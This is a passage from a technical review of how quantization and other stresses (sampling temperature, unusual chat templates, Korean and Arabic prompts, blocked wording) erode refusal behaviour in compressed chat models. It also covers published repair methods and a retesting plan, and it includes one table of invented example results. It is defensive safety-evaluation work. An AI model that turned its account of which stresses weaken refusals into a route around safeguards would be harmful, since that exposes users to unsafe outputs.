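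Prasad and Pal (2026) ran the largest test of quantization and sampling temperature together in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. For seven of the models, the 4-bit builds complied with attacks no more often than the originals. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest safety to begin with, where compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

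Prasad and Pal also calculated whether quantization and the change in temperature amplify each other's effects. If quantization alone adds 4 points of compliance and temperature alone adds 6, a combined increase above 10 would indicate amplification. Their index of this effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly below zero, so the combined harm was usually no more than the sum of the two separate harms.

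This is the best direct evidence against a gap that generally widens with load, but the load was mild. Higher temperature often changed average compliance only modestly, and a load that barely affects the original model can't reveal much about a compressed build. Higher temperature did make decisions less consistent, with up to 53% flipping at a temperature of 1 in vulnerable models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) likewise reports that the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Test results based on only one reply per prompt at a high temperature therefore depend a good deal on chance.

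That study also found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, possibly because the replies had become too incoherent to help anyone. Any heavy load can lower compliance this way, so incoherent replies need their own category.

### Unfamiliar chat formats

Chat programs wrap each message in a template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that the safety mechanisms of aligned models tend to depend on this template region. A model might then refuse reliably in its usual format but less reliably when a program formats the conversation differently, whether deliberately or by mistake.

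Kaya describes *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026), which tested the chat format in GGUF builds using a reply that had already begun to comply. The failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Small models at 2 bits often fail at everything, so this doesn't show that an odd format exposes hidden damage in a build people would want to use. Testing that would require running a 4-bit build and its original with the correct template and with a slightly wrong one, on both harmless and harmful requests.

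### Languages other than English

Al Hakim and colleagues found that quantization did more damage in Korean and Arabic than in English, and their figures come closest to showing a widening gap. They gave three chat models the same harmful requests in all three languages. The table shows the share of safe replies from each original model and the change in percentage points after 4-bit compression.

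| Model | Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| | AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| | AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| | AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |

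The GPTQ build of Qwen is the clearest example of hidden loss. It matched the original model in English but scored 7 to 9 points below it in the other two languages, where the original itself had dropped only about 6 points from its English result. One of the 8-bit methods changed Qwen's results by about one point or less in every language.

The Llama figures look more dramatic but are harder to use. The original model gave safe replies to only 15% of the Korean requests, so the test was already too hard for it before compression. The GPTQ version also scored only 34.7 on SafetyBench, compared with 76.5 for the original, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the damage.

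Alternatively, the builds may have become worse at Korean and Arabic in general. Al Hakim and colleagues count unrelated or nonsensical replies separately, so safe replies can fall without harmful ones rising. Testing the builds on harmless requests in the same languages would help separate lost safety from lost fluency. Either way, the result is a warning for a team whose users write in Korean, and translated prompts are among the easiest stress tests to add.

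### Rare words and forced wording

Rare vocabulary can also stress a compressed model. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small GGUF builds can define the words they use. The common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, was stable in every build with at least a billion weights except one, which lost 5%. Below 4 bits, models of up to about 2 billion weights could lose the definitions of rare words while still writing fluently. The paper recommends testing 100 common words to quickly identify completely broken builds, and testing the rare words themselves where precision matters. A build might therefore fail to refuse a harmful request in specialist vocabulary that it would refuse in plain words, but this has not yet been tested.

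*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled way to make a model depart from its usual output. Whenever the model is about to begin a new word, a program blocks its one, two, four or eight most probable choices and makes it use the next most probable one. The prompt stays the same. The load is the extra surprise, in bits, of the replacement compared with the model's top choice. If the top choice had a probability of 50% and the replacement has 12.5%, the load is two bits.

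Blocking one choice made some models much worse at school maths problems. The chat version of Gemma 3 12B still solved 90% of the problems it had solved before, but Qwen2.5 7B solved only 48% and Llama 3.1 8B only 16%. The method is not useful for comparisons when it breaks the task itself. Almost no computer programs still worked under it, because required keywords have no synonyms, and blocking choices in the middle of words reduced accuracy to between 1% and 5%.

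To check whether running models at 4 bits had affected their results, Kamijo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment at 16 bits. This check, which is also a stress test of compression, covered ten models at five loads, including no load. In 47 of the 50 comparisons, the two versions differed by at most 7 points. The only large exception was the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B with two choices blocked, which solved 62% of the problems at 16 bits, 58% at 8 bits and 44% at 4 bits.

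The 18-point gap appears only under load, as masked damage would, but it may be due to chance. Each figure comes from about 100 problems, and the gap is the largest of 50 differences. The same model also showed no comparable gap at the next heavier load, although a real loss of margin should affect neighbouring loads too. The other comparisons suggest that 4-bit rounding mostly did not make reasoning more fragile.

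To test safety, Kamijo and colleagues propose checking whether a model can still refuse in another way when its standard refusal wording is unavailable, but they did not run this test. It would need the uncompressed model as a comparison, since a refusal that depends on one stock phrase may have been fragile before compression.

### Internal measurements as biomarkers

A blood test can detect disease in a patient who still does well on memory tests. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for language models, measuring whether a model detects danger before it writes the first word of its reply.

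The model reads a prompt but does not answer it. At every layer, a tool called the Jacobian lens estimates which words the model's internal state makes most available for later use. The program counts how many of the top 100 belong to a fixed list of 170 words about risk, illegality and refusal, then adds up the counts over all layers. The researchers did this for 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The recognition score is the chance that a random dangerous prompt has a higher total than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

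A second score does the same with 47 words about willingness to help. Safety headroom combines the two:

headroom = recognition score − (compliance score − 0.5)

Only changes in headroom are meaningful, because models differ in how they word a polite refusal. At 8 bits, the recognition score changed by no more than 0.011 in any of six models. The table shows the 4-bit results for four of these models and for a version of Qwen3 4B with its ability to refuse removed. Another model judged which replies were harmful.

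| Model | Recognition, original | Recognition, 4-bit | Change in headroom | Harmful replies, original | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | −0.013 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | −0.044 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | −0.052 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | −0.088 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | +0.073 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

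The three ordinary Qwen models lost headroom at 4 bits, but none gave more harmful replies. Masked damage would produce this pattern, but so would a measurement that has little to do with behaviour. Prosvirnin and colleagues did not test the models under load, which is the test that could distinguish the two explanations.

The headroom measurement may be unreliable, because most of the lost headroom in the two larger Qwen models comes from the compliance score, which the researchers consider less stable than recognition. Gemma scored high on compliance even though it refused 95.8% of dangerous prompts, apparently because polite refusals contain helpful-sounding words. Compression could therefore lower the measured headroom just by changing the style of a model's refusals. Other internal signals, including Kadadekar's four probes, have also worked less well than hoped.

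Prosvirnin and colleagues say that a passing result is "not a safety certification" and only clears a build for behavioural tests. Doctors validated their blood test against a more direct measure of the disease. The equivalent here would be to record the headroom of perhaps twenty builds, put them under load and see whether those with the largest drops in headroom fail first. Until then, the measurement can help a team choose which builds to stress first, since it needs only one forward pass per prompt and no judge.

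### A worked test plan

Suppose a team wants to release a compressed copy of a chat model with 8 billion weights. It makes an 8-bit null build, two 4-bit builds using different methods, A and B, and a 3-bit build. All four run in the same program as the original, with the same template and settings.

The team picks one load, the number of unrelated instructions in the same message, and sets three levels of it by testing only the original model on 100 spare requests. The original should refuse practically everything with no load, about 98% of requests at the moderate level, and about 84% at the heavy level, so that even the original sometimes fails.

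Every model then receives the same 600 harmful and 300 harmless requests at each level, producing 13,500 replies in total. A judge sorts the replies into refusals, compliant replies and incoherent ones. People check a sample from every model at every level, because a judge that is accurate on short replies may not be accurate on long ones.

The team writes down its decision rule before it sees any results:

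1. The 8-bit build has to pass the whole test. If it fails, the team looks for a fault in the test first.
2. Without load, a build may lose at most 2 points of refusals.
3. At either load, the extra loss may be at most 5 points.
4. Refusals of harmless requests and incoherent replies may rise by at most 5 points at any level.

In each case, the upper end of the 90% interval has to stay below the limit. The table gives invented results for the share of harmful requests refused and the gap from the original model in percentage points.

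| Model | No load | Moderate load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 97.7% | 84.2% |
| 8-bit | 100.0% (0.0) | 97.3% (0.3) | 84.7% (−0.5) |
| 4-bit, method A | 100.0% (0.0) | 93.3% (4.3) | 69.2% (15.0) |
| 4-bit, method B | 90.0% (10.0) | 88.0% (9.7) | 75.7% (8.5) |
| 3-bit | 97.7% (2.3) | 50.0% (47.7) | 15.8% (68.3) |

Method A shows masked damage, since it refused all 600 plain requests but its gap from the original model widened as the load increased. If 120 refusals disappeared at the heavy level and 30 new ones appeared, the churn is 25% and the net loss is 15 points, with a 90% interval from 11.8 to 18.2. The build fails the third rule by a wide margin.

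Method B has unmeasured damage. It always complies with one tenth of the requests, perhaps all on the same topic, and otherwise behaves like the original. A plain test detects this immediately, and adding a load slightly narrows the gap with the original. A large plain test can barely detect the damage in the 3-bit build, but adding a load makes it obvious.

The team can also test whether the load affects method A's build more than the original or whether the build started with a smaller margin. Using the refusal formula to convert the rates back into margins, the team finds that the original has a margin of 2.0 standard deviations at the moderate load and 1.0 at the heavy load, while method A's build has 1.5 and 0.5. The build is half a standard deviation behind at both levels, so the load only revealed a loss that was already there. If the build had refused just 50% at the heavy load, it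 would have been a full standard deviation behind, which would mean that compression had also made the model more sensitive to the load.

With 600 requests, a build with no true extra loss can still fail by chance. If its churn under heavy load were 18%, it would fail to meet the 5-point limit at that level about 11% of the time. Testing several kinds of load gives every build more chances to fail, so a team should repeat any surprising failure on fresh requests before rejecting the build. A pass covers only the loads tested, so a build that passes with eight instructions in English may still fail in Korean.

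## Repairing a compressed model and testing it again

When a build fails a safety test, replacing it is often easier than repairing it. A second 4-bit build of a small model takes minutes, while the published repairs need extra data, extra computing or both. The options below start with the simplest. They all assume a build that still works, because a model that has collapsed at 2 bits no longer has the signal that a light repair would strengthen.

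### More bits or another format

Al Hakim and colleagues compared five formats on three chat models. Two 8-bit formats, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed closest to the originals. On harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, FP8 never reduced the share of safe replies by more than 2.4 points, while both 4-bit methods sometimes reduced it far more. An 8-bit build needs about twice the memory of a 4-bit build.

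However, a third 8-bit format, SmoothQuant, broke Gemma 7B so badly that it wrote only irrelevant or invalid replies. The classifiers for two of the safety tests marked all of those replies as harmful, so a team should read some replies before trying to repair an apparent safety problem.

Chen and colleagues report that an LLM.int8() build of Llama 2 complied with 19.2% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original model in their standard test. As with their 8-bit AWQ builds, the test itself may have caused part of the increase, so a team that sees such a loss of safety should first check its prompts, settings and software.

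### Protecting selected weights

If 8 bits take too much memory, a team can keep only the most important weights at high precision. Critical weight protection, which Al Hakim and colleagues propose, gives each weight a score:

score = I(safety) − β × I(general)

Here I is the average squared gradient, where the gradient measures how quickly the model's error on a set of examples changes when the weight changes. Suppose β is 1. If one weight has an I of 9 for safety and 2 for general ability, and another has 10 and 12, the first scores 7 and the second −2. The method therefore protects the first, even though the second matters slightly more for safety.

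The safety score used 128 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and the general ability score used 128 ordinary instructions. A similar score was added for fairness. The top 60% of weights stayed at 16 bits, and the rest were rounded to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Korean, original | Korean, AWQ | Korean, protected | Arabic, original | Arabic, AWQ | Arabic, protected |
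|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The Llama results are better than preserving weights alone should produce. Keeping weights exact should bring a build closer to its original, but this build gave safe replies more often than the original did, by 51 points in Korean and 57 points in Arabic. It may refuse more requests of every kind in those languages, or something else in the test may have changed. The protected builds followed ordinary instructions about as well as the originals, so blanket refusal in English is unlikely, but this doesn't show how they handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

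Memory is a bigger problem, because keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 averages 11.2 bits per weight (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4), which makes the "4-bit" build larger than an 8-bit one. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4. That version of Llama still gave harmful replies less often than the original on one English test (4.8% against 6.1%), but accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

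It is also unclear how much the scoring rule matters. An older rule called SNIP, which multiplies a weight by its gradient, did better on one safety test and worse on another. A build that protected a random 20% of the weights would be a useful comparison.

### Changing the goal of quantization

Some quantization methods multiply a layer's weights by a matrix before rounding and multiply its inputs by the inverse. The two cancel out exactly if nothing is rounded, but a well-chosen matrix makes the rounding do less harm. Wee and colleagues choose these matrices with the contrastive alignment loss:

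loss = KL(tuned ‖ build) − α × KL(base ‖ build)

"Tuned" is the original chat model and "base" is the same model before fine-tuning. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over the possible next words, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The first term keeps the compressed model close to the chat model on the chat model's 500 most likely words. The second term pushes it away from the base model on the 500 words where the base and chat models differ most. They set α to 0.75.

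Suppose only two words are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. The chat model gives the refusing word a probability of 90%, and the base model gives it 20%.

| Build's probability of refusing | KL from the chat model | KL from the base model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.83 | −0.59 |
| 90% (same as the chat model) | 0.00 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 97% | 0.05 | 2.31 | −1.68 |

A lower loss is better, so the method favors the build that refuses more often than the original. Wee and colleagues argue in an appendix that an exact match is optimal when α is 1 and the loss covers every word, but in the same example the match has a loss of −1.36 and the third build has a lower one, −2.26. The loss has no lower limit. When they tried the version that covers every word, perplexity rose to 69,031. Restricting the words kept it at 8.43, and the matrices leave limited room to overshoot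 because they can only reshape the rounding error. Still, the loss gives a specific reason to measure over-refusal, which the study doesn't do.

The method takes little compute. For Llama 2 7B, it took about 26 minutes on one data-centre chip, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method it builds on. It needs only 128 samples of encyclopaedia text, but it also needs the base model, which some developers don't release. Perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 2's general accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

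The gain of 2.6 points on SafetyBench for Llama 3.1 may be partly luck. As the number of words in the second term rose from 0 to 1,000, the score moved unevenly between 57.0 and 60.1, and the study uses the setting with the highest score. SafetyBench scores are also weak evidence about refusals. The study also measured compliance with AdvBench requests, but only for Qwen2 7B, where compliance was lowest with the new loss.

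### Restoring safety lost in fine-tuning

A compressed model may be unsafe because someone fine-tuned it before compressing it. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to undo that earlier damage. They first run harmful and harmless requests through the model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer, they fit a simple classifier, called a probe, that gives the layer's activity a score z, which is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model, adjusting its scales and clipping limits to minimise two penalties:

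- for a harmless request, the squared change in the layer's output
- for a harmful request, λ × ln(1 + e^(−z)), where λ sets the weight of this penalty

If the fine-tuned model's activity on a harmful request scores −1, the second penalty is 1.31 × λ. At a score of 3, it is 0.05 × λ. Quantization therefore mostly preserves the model's activity on harmless requests and moves its activity on harmful ones back to where the probe detects them. In effect, the method searches for a compression error that pushes the model towards refusing, which fits Kaya's finding that an error's direction matters as well as its size.

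Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. Afterward, 44.2% of its replies to harmful requests were harmful. Their quantization method, which uses 8 bits for both the weights and the values passed between layers, reduced this to 8.7%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. The share of harmful replies fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The repair needs 7 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-weight model and takes about 40 minutes on a high-end gaming card.

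The results were weaker with 4-bit weights, where 13.6% of replies were harmful and MMLU accuracy was 45.4%. When the numbers passed between layers were also stored in 4 bits, only 2.9% of replies were harmful, but accuracy dropped to 28.4%, close to guessing, and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues call the low rate of harmful replies meaningless.

They also tested a simpler remedy, which leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and adds them when people use the model. It reduced the share of harmful replies from 44.2% to 15.0% without changing the compression step. A team that fine-tunes its own models could try this first.

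### Patching a finished build

Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues developed, trains a build that someone has already quantized. It works in four steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the build. Label the original's reply as preferred and the build's as rejected.
2. Score every weight with the SNIP rule and select the top 60%. Repeat the selection at intervals, because the important weights change during training.
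3. Train small added matrices to favour the preferred replies, changing only the selected weights.
4. Round the changes to the build's own format.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, a common way of training on pairs of replies. Its loss is

−ln σ(β × (a − b))

where a is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply, b is the same for the rejected reply, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as a pulls ahead of b. Nobody has to label the replies, and because the original model provides the preferred ones, the training aims at the original's behaviour rather than at refusal in general.

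After patching with ordinary conversations, the 4-bit Llama 2 7B complied with 1.8% of harmful requests. The original complied with 0.3%, and builds made with the other methods that used the same data complied with 16.9% to 42.3%. The patched Gemma 7B complied with 10.1%, compared with 9.2% for its original. The patched Llama complied with 5.9% of requests at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, so the patch did not fully make up for heavier compression. When ten harmful examples replaced the ordinary conversations, compliance at 4 bits was 13.5%.

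Patching took 1.2 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one chip), and the file grew to 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 2.8 for the smallest 4-bit builds. Training only selected weights mainly saves time. Training all the weights gave 1.6% compliance in 2.1 GPU-hours, while training 20% of them gave 13.9% in half an hour. The patched model's score on ordinary questions did not fall.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the selected weights at 16 bits. They tested this protected version under six sampling settings, the closest thing in their study to a test under load. Plain 4-bit AWQ raised Llama 2's compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 points, depending on the setting, while the protected version raised it by at most 1.3. (The largest increase for plain AWQ is 12.6 points if calculated from the study's text, which gives the same AWQ result but a different rate for the original model.)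 If they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, as in their default setting, the protected version also averages 11.2 bits per weight. They did not report the same comparison for the builds patched by training.

### Training the original to tolerate error

The last option is to change the original before compressing it, which only makes sense for a team that can train the full model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, first give a chat model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then ten steps of zeroth-order training. This second kind never calculates a gradient directly. It nudges the weights in a random direction v, then in the opposite direction, and compares the loss:

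estimated gradient = (loss at θ + βv − loss at θ − βv) / 2β × v

where θ stands for the weights and β for the size of the nudge. If β is 0.001 and the two losses are 0.520 and 0.516, the slope along v is 0.004 / 0.002 = 2, so the weights take a small step against v. Every loss in this calculation comes from a slightly disturbed model, so the training favours weights whose neighbours are also safe. Rounding moves a model to one of those neighbours.

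In the main version, the ten steps change only the layers where noise or rounding harms safety most. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

| Condition | Original | After safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and numbers between layers | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
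| Noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Noise in the numbers between layers | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the safety improvement, but it also raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4 and lowered general accuracy by 1.2 points. The zeroth-order steps barely reduced quality any further. They took two and a half minutes, compared with 19 for the safety training, and used about a third as much peak memory.

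It is doubtful that the ten steps help at 4 bits. Liu and colleagues tried four versions, one on all layers and three on layers chosen by different rules. Before rounding, the four models were nearly identical, with 6.7% to 7.0% harmful replies. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, the rates were 6.7%, 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%. A tiny change in the weights can evidently change the rounding enough to shift the rate of harmful replies by several percentage points, which is more than the method's own gain.

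The same safety training did not repair Qwen2 7B when both its weights and the numbers passed between its layers were compressed to 4 bits. Its perplexity stayed in the thousands. After the training, one classifier marked 0.3% of the model's replies as harmful and another marked 87%.

### Whether a repair restores the margin

A repair can restore a compressed model's refusal rate without restoring its decision margin. In the earlier formula, with noise of 1, a build with an average margin of 1 refuses only 84% of plain harmful requests and fails the plain test. Raising the margin to 2.5 lets it pass, but under load it would still refuse far less often than an original model with a margin of 4.

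None of the five studies reports the margin of refusals in the original and repaired builds. Their main results also omit over-refusal rates, so some of the gains could come from models that refuse too much.

| Repair | Data used for the repair | Safety tests | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical weight protection | AdvBench, plus fairness and general text | Four other sets | Korean and Arabic; varied sampling on one test |
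| Contrastive alignment loss | Encyclopaedia text | SafetyBench; AdvBench for one model | None |
| Q-realign | Harmful requests from BeaverTails, plus harmless ones | AdvBench | None |
| Q-resafe | Ordinary conversations, or examples based on AdvBench | AdvBench | Varied sampling, only for the version without training |
| Zeroth-order training | A separate set of safety examples | HarmBench | Noise, but not on compressed builds |

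Most of the repairs therefore worked on requests from a different collection than the one used for the repair, though the requests were usually of the same plain kind. The exception is Q-resafe with harmful examples, which took both its repair examples and its test requests from AdvBench.

Tan and colleagues came closest to measuring reserve. They took the distance between the model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and divided it by the typical spread within each group. This ratio rose in most layers after the repair, but the repair trains the model to separate the two groups, so some increase is expected. A model can also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still give refusal only a slightly higher probability than compliance.

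Liu and colleagues applied noise at several strengths, but only to uncompressed models. At the noise level in the table, harmful replies rose by 15.0 points in the original model, 14.4 after safety training and 12.9 after the zeroth-order steps. Safety training thus gave the model a better starting point but left it almost as sensitive to this noise as before. A direct check would apply the same load to the original, the failed build and the repaired build, and measure the margin on requests that all three refuse.

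### A retest checklist

The team should treat the repaired model as a new build and compare it with both the original model and the build that failed.

1. Use harmful requests that played no part in finding the fault or tuning the repair.
2. Include harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous, and count incoherent replies separately.
3. Repeat the load that the build failed, and add one that the repair did not target.
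4. Run the ordinary quality tests again, and record the repaired file's real size. If an 8-bit build is no larger, test that too.
5. Investigate any large difference from the original, including a rise in refusals.

Later changes need different amounts of testing. An exact copy of the tested file, run with the same software and settings, needs no new test.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
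| The original's weights, including any fine-tuning | The new original first, then every build made from it |
| The compression method, number of bits, calibration text or protected weights | The full comparison, including load |
| The program that runs the model, its version or the type of chip | The build in the old and new set-ups on the same prompts; the full comparison if the shift exceeds the agreed limit |
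| The chat template or system prompt | Refusals and over-refusal, for both the original and the build |
| Temperature or other sampling settings | Refusals, with several replies per prompt |
| Rounding of the cache | Refusals and long prompts, with the same cache setting for the original |
| The languages or tasks that users bring | A load test in that language or task |
| The judge | A hand-labelled sample from both models, then all the stored replies |
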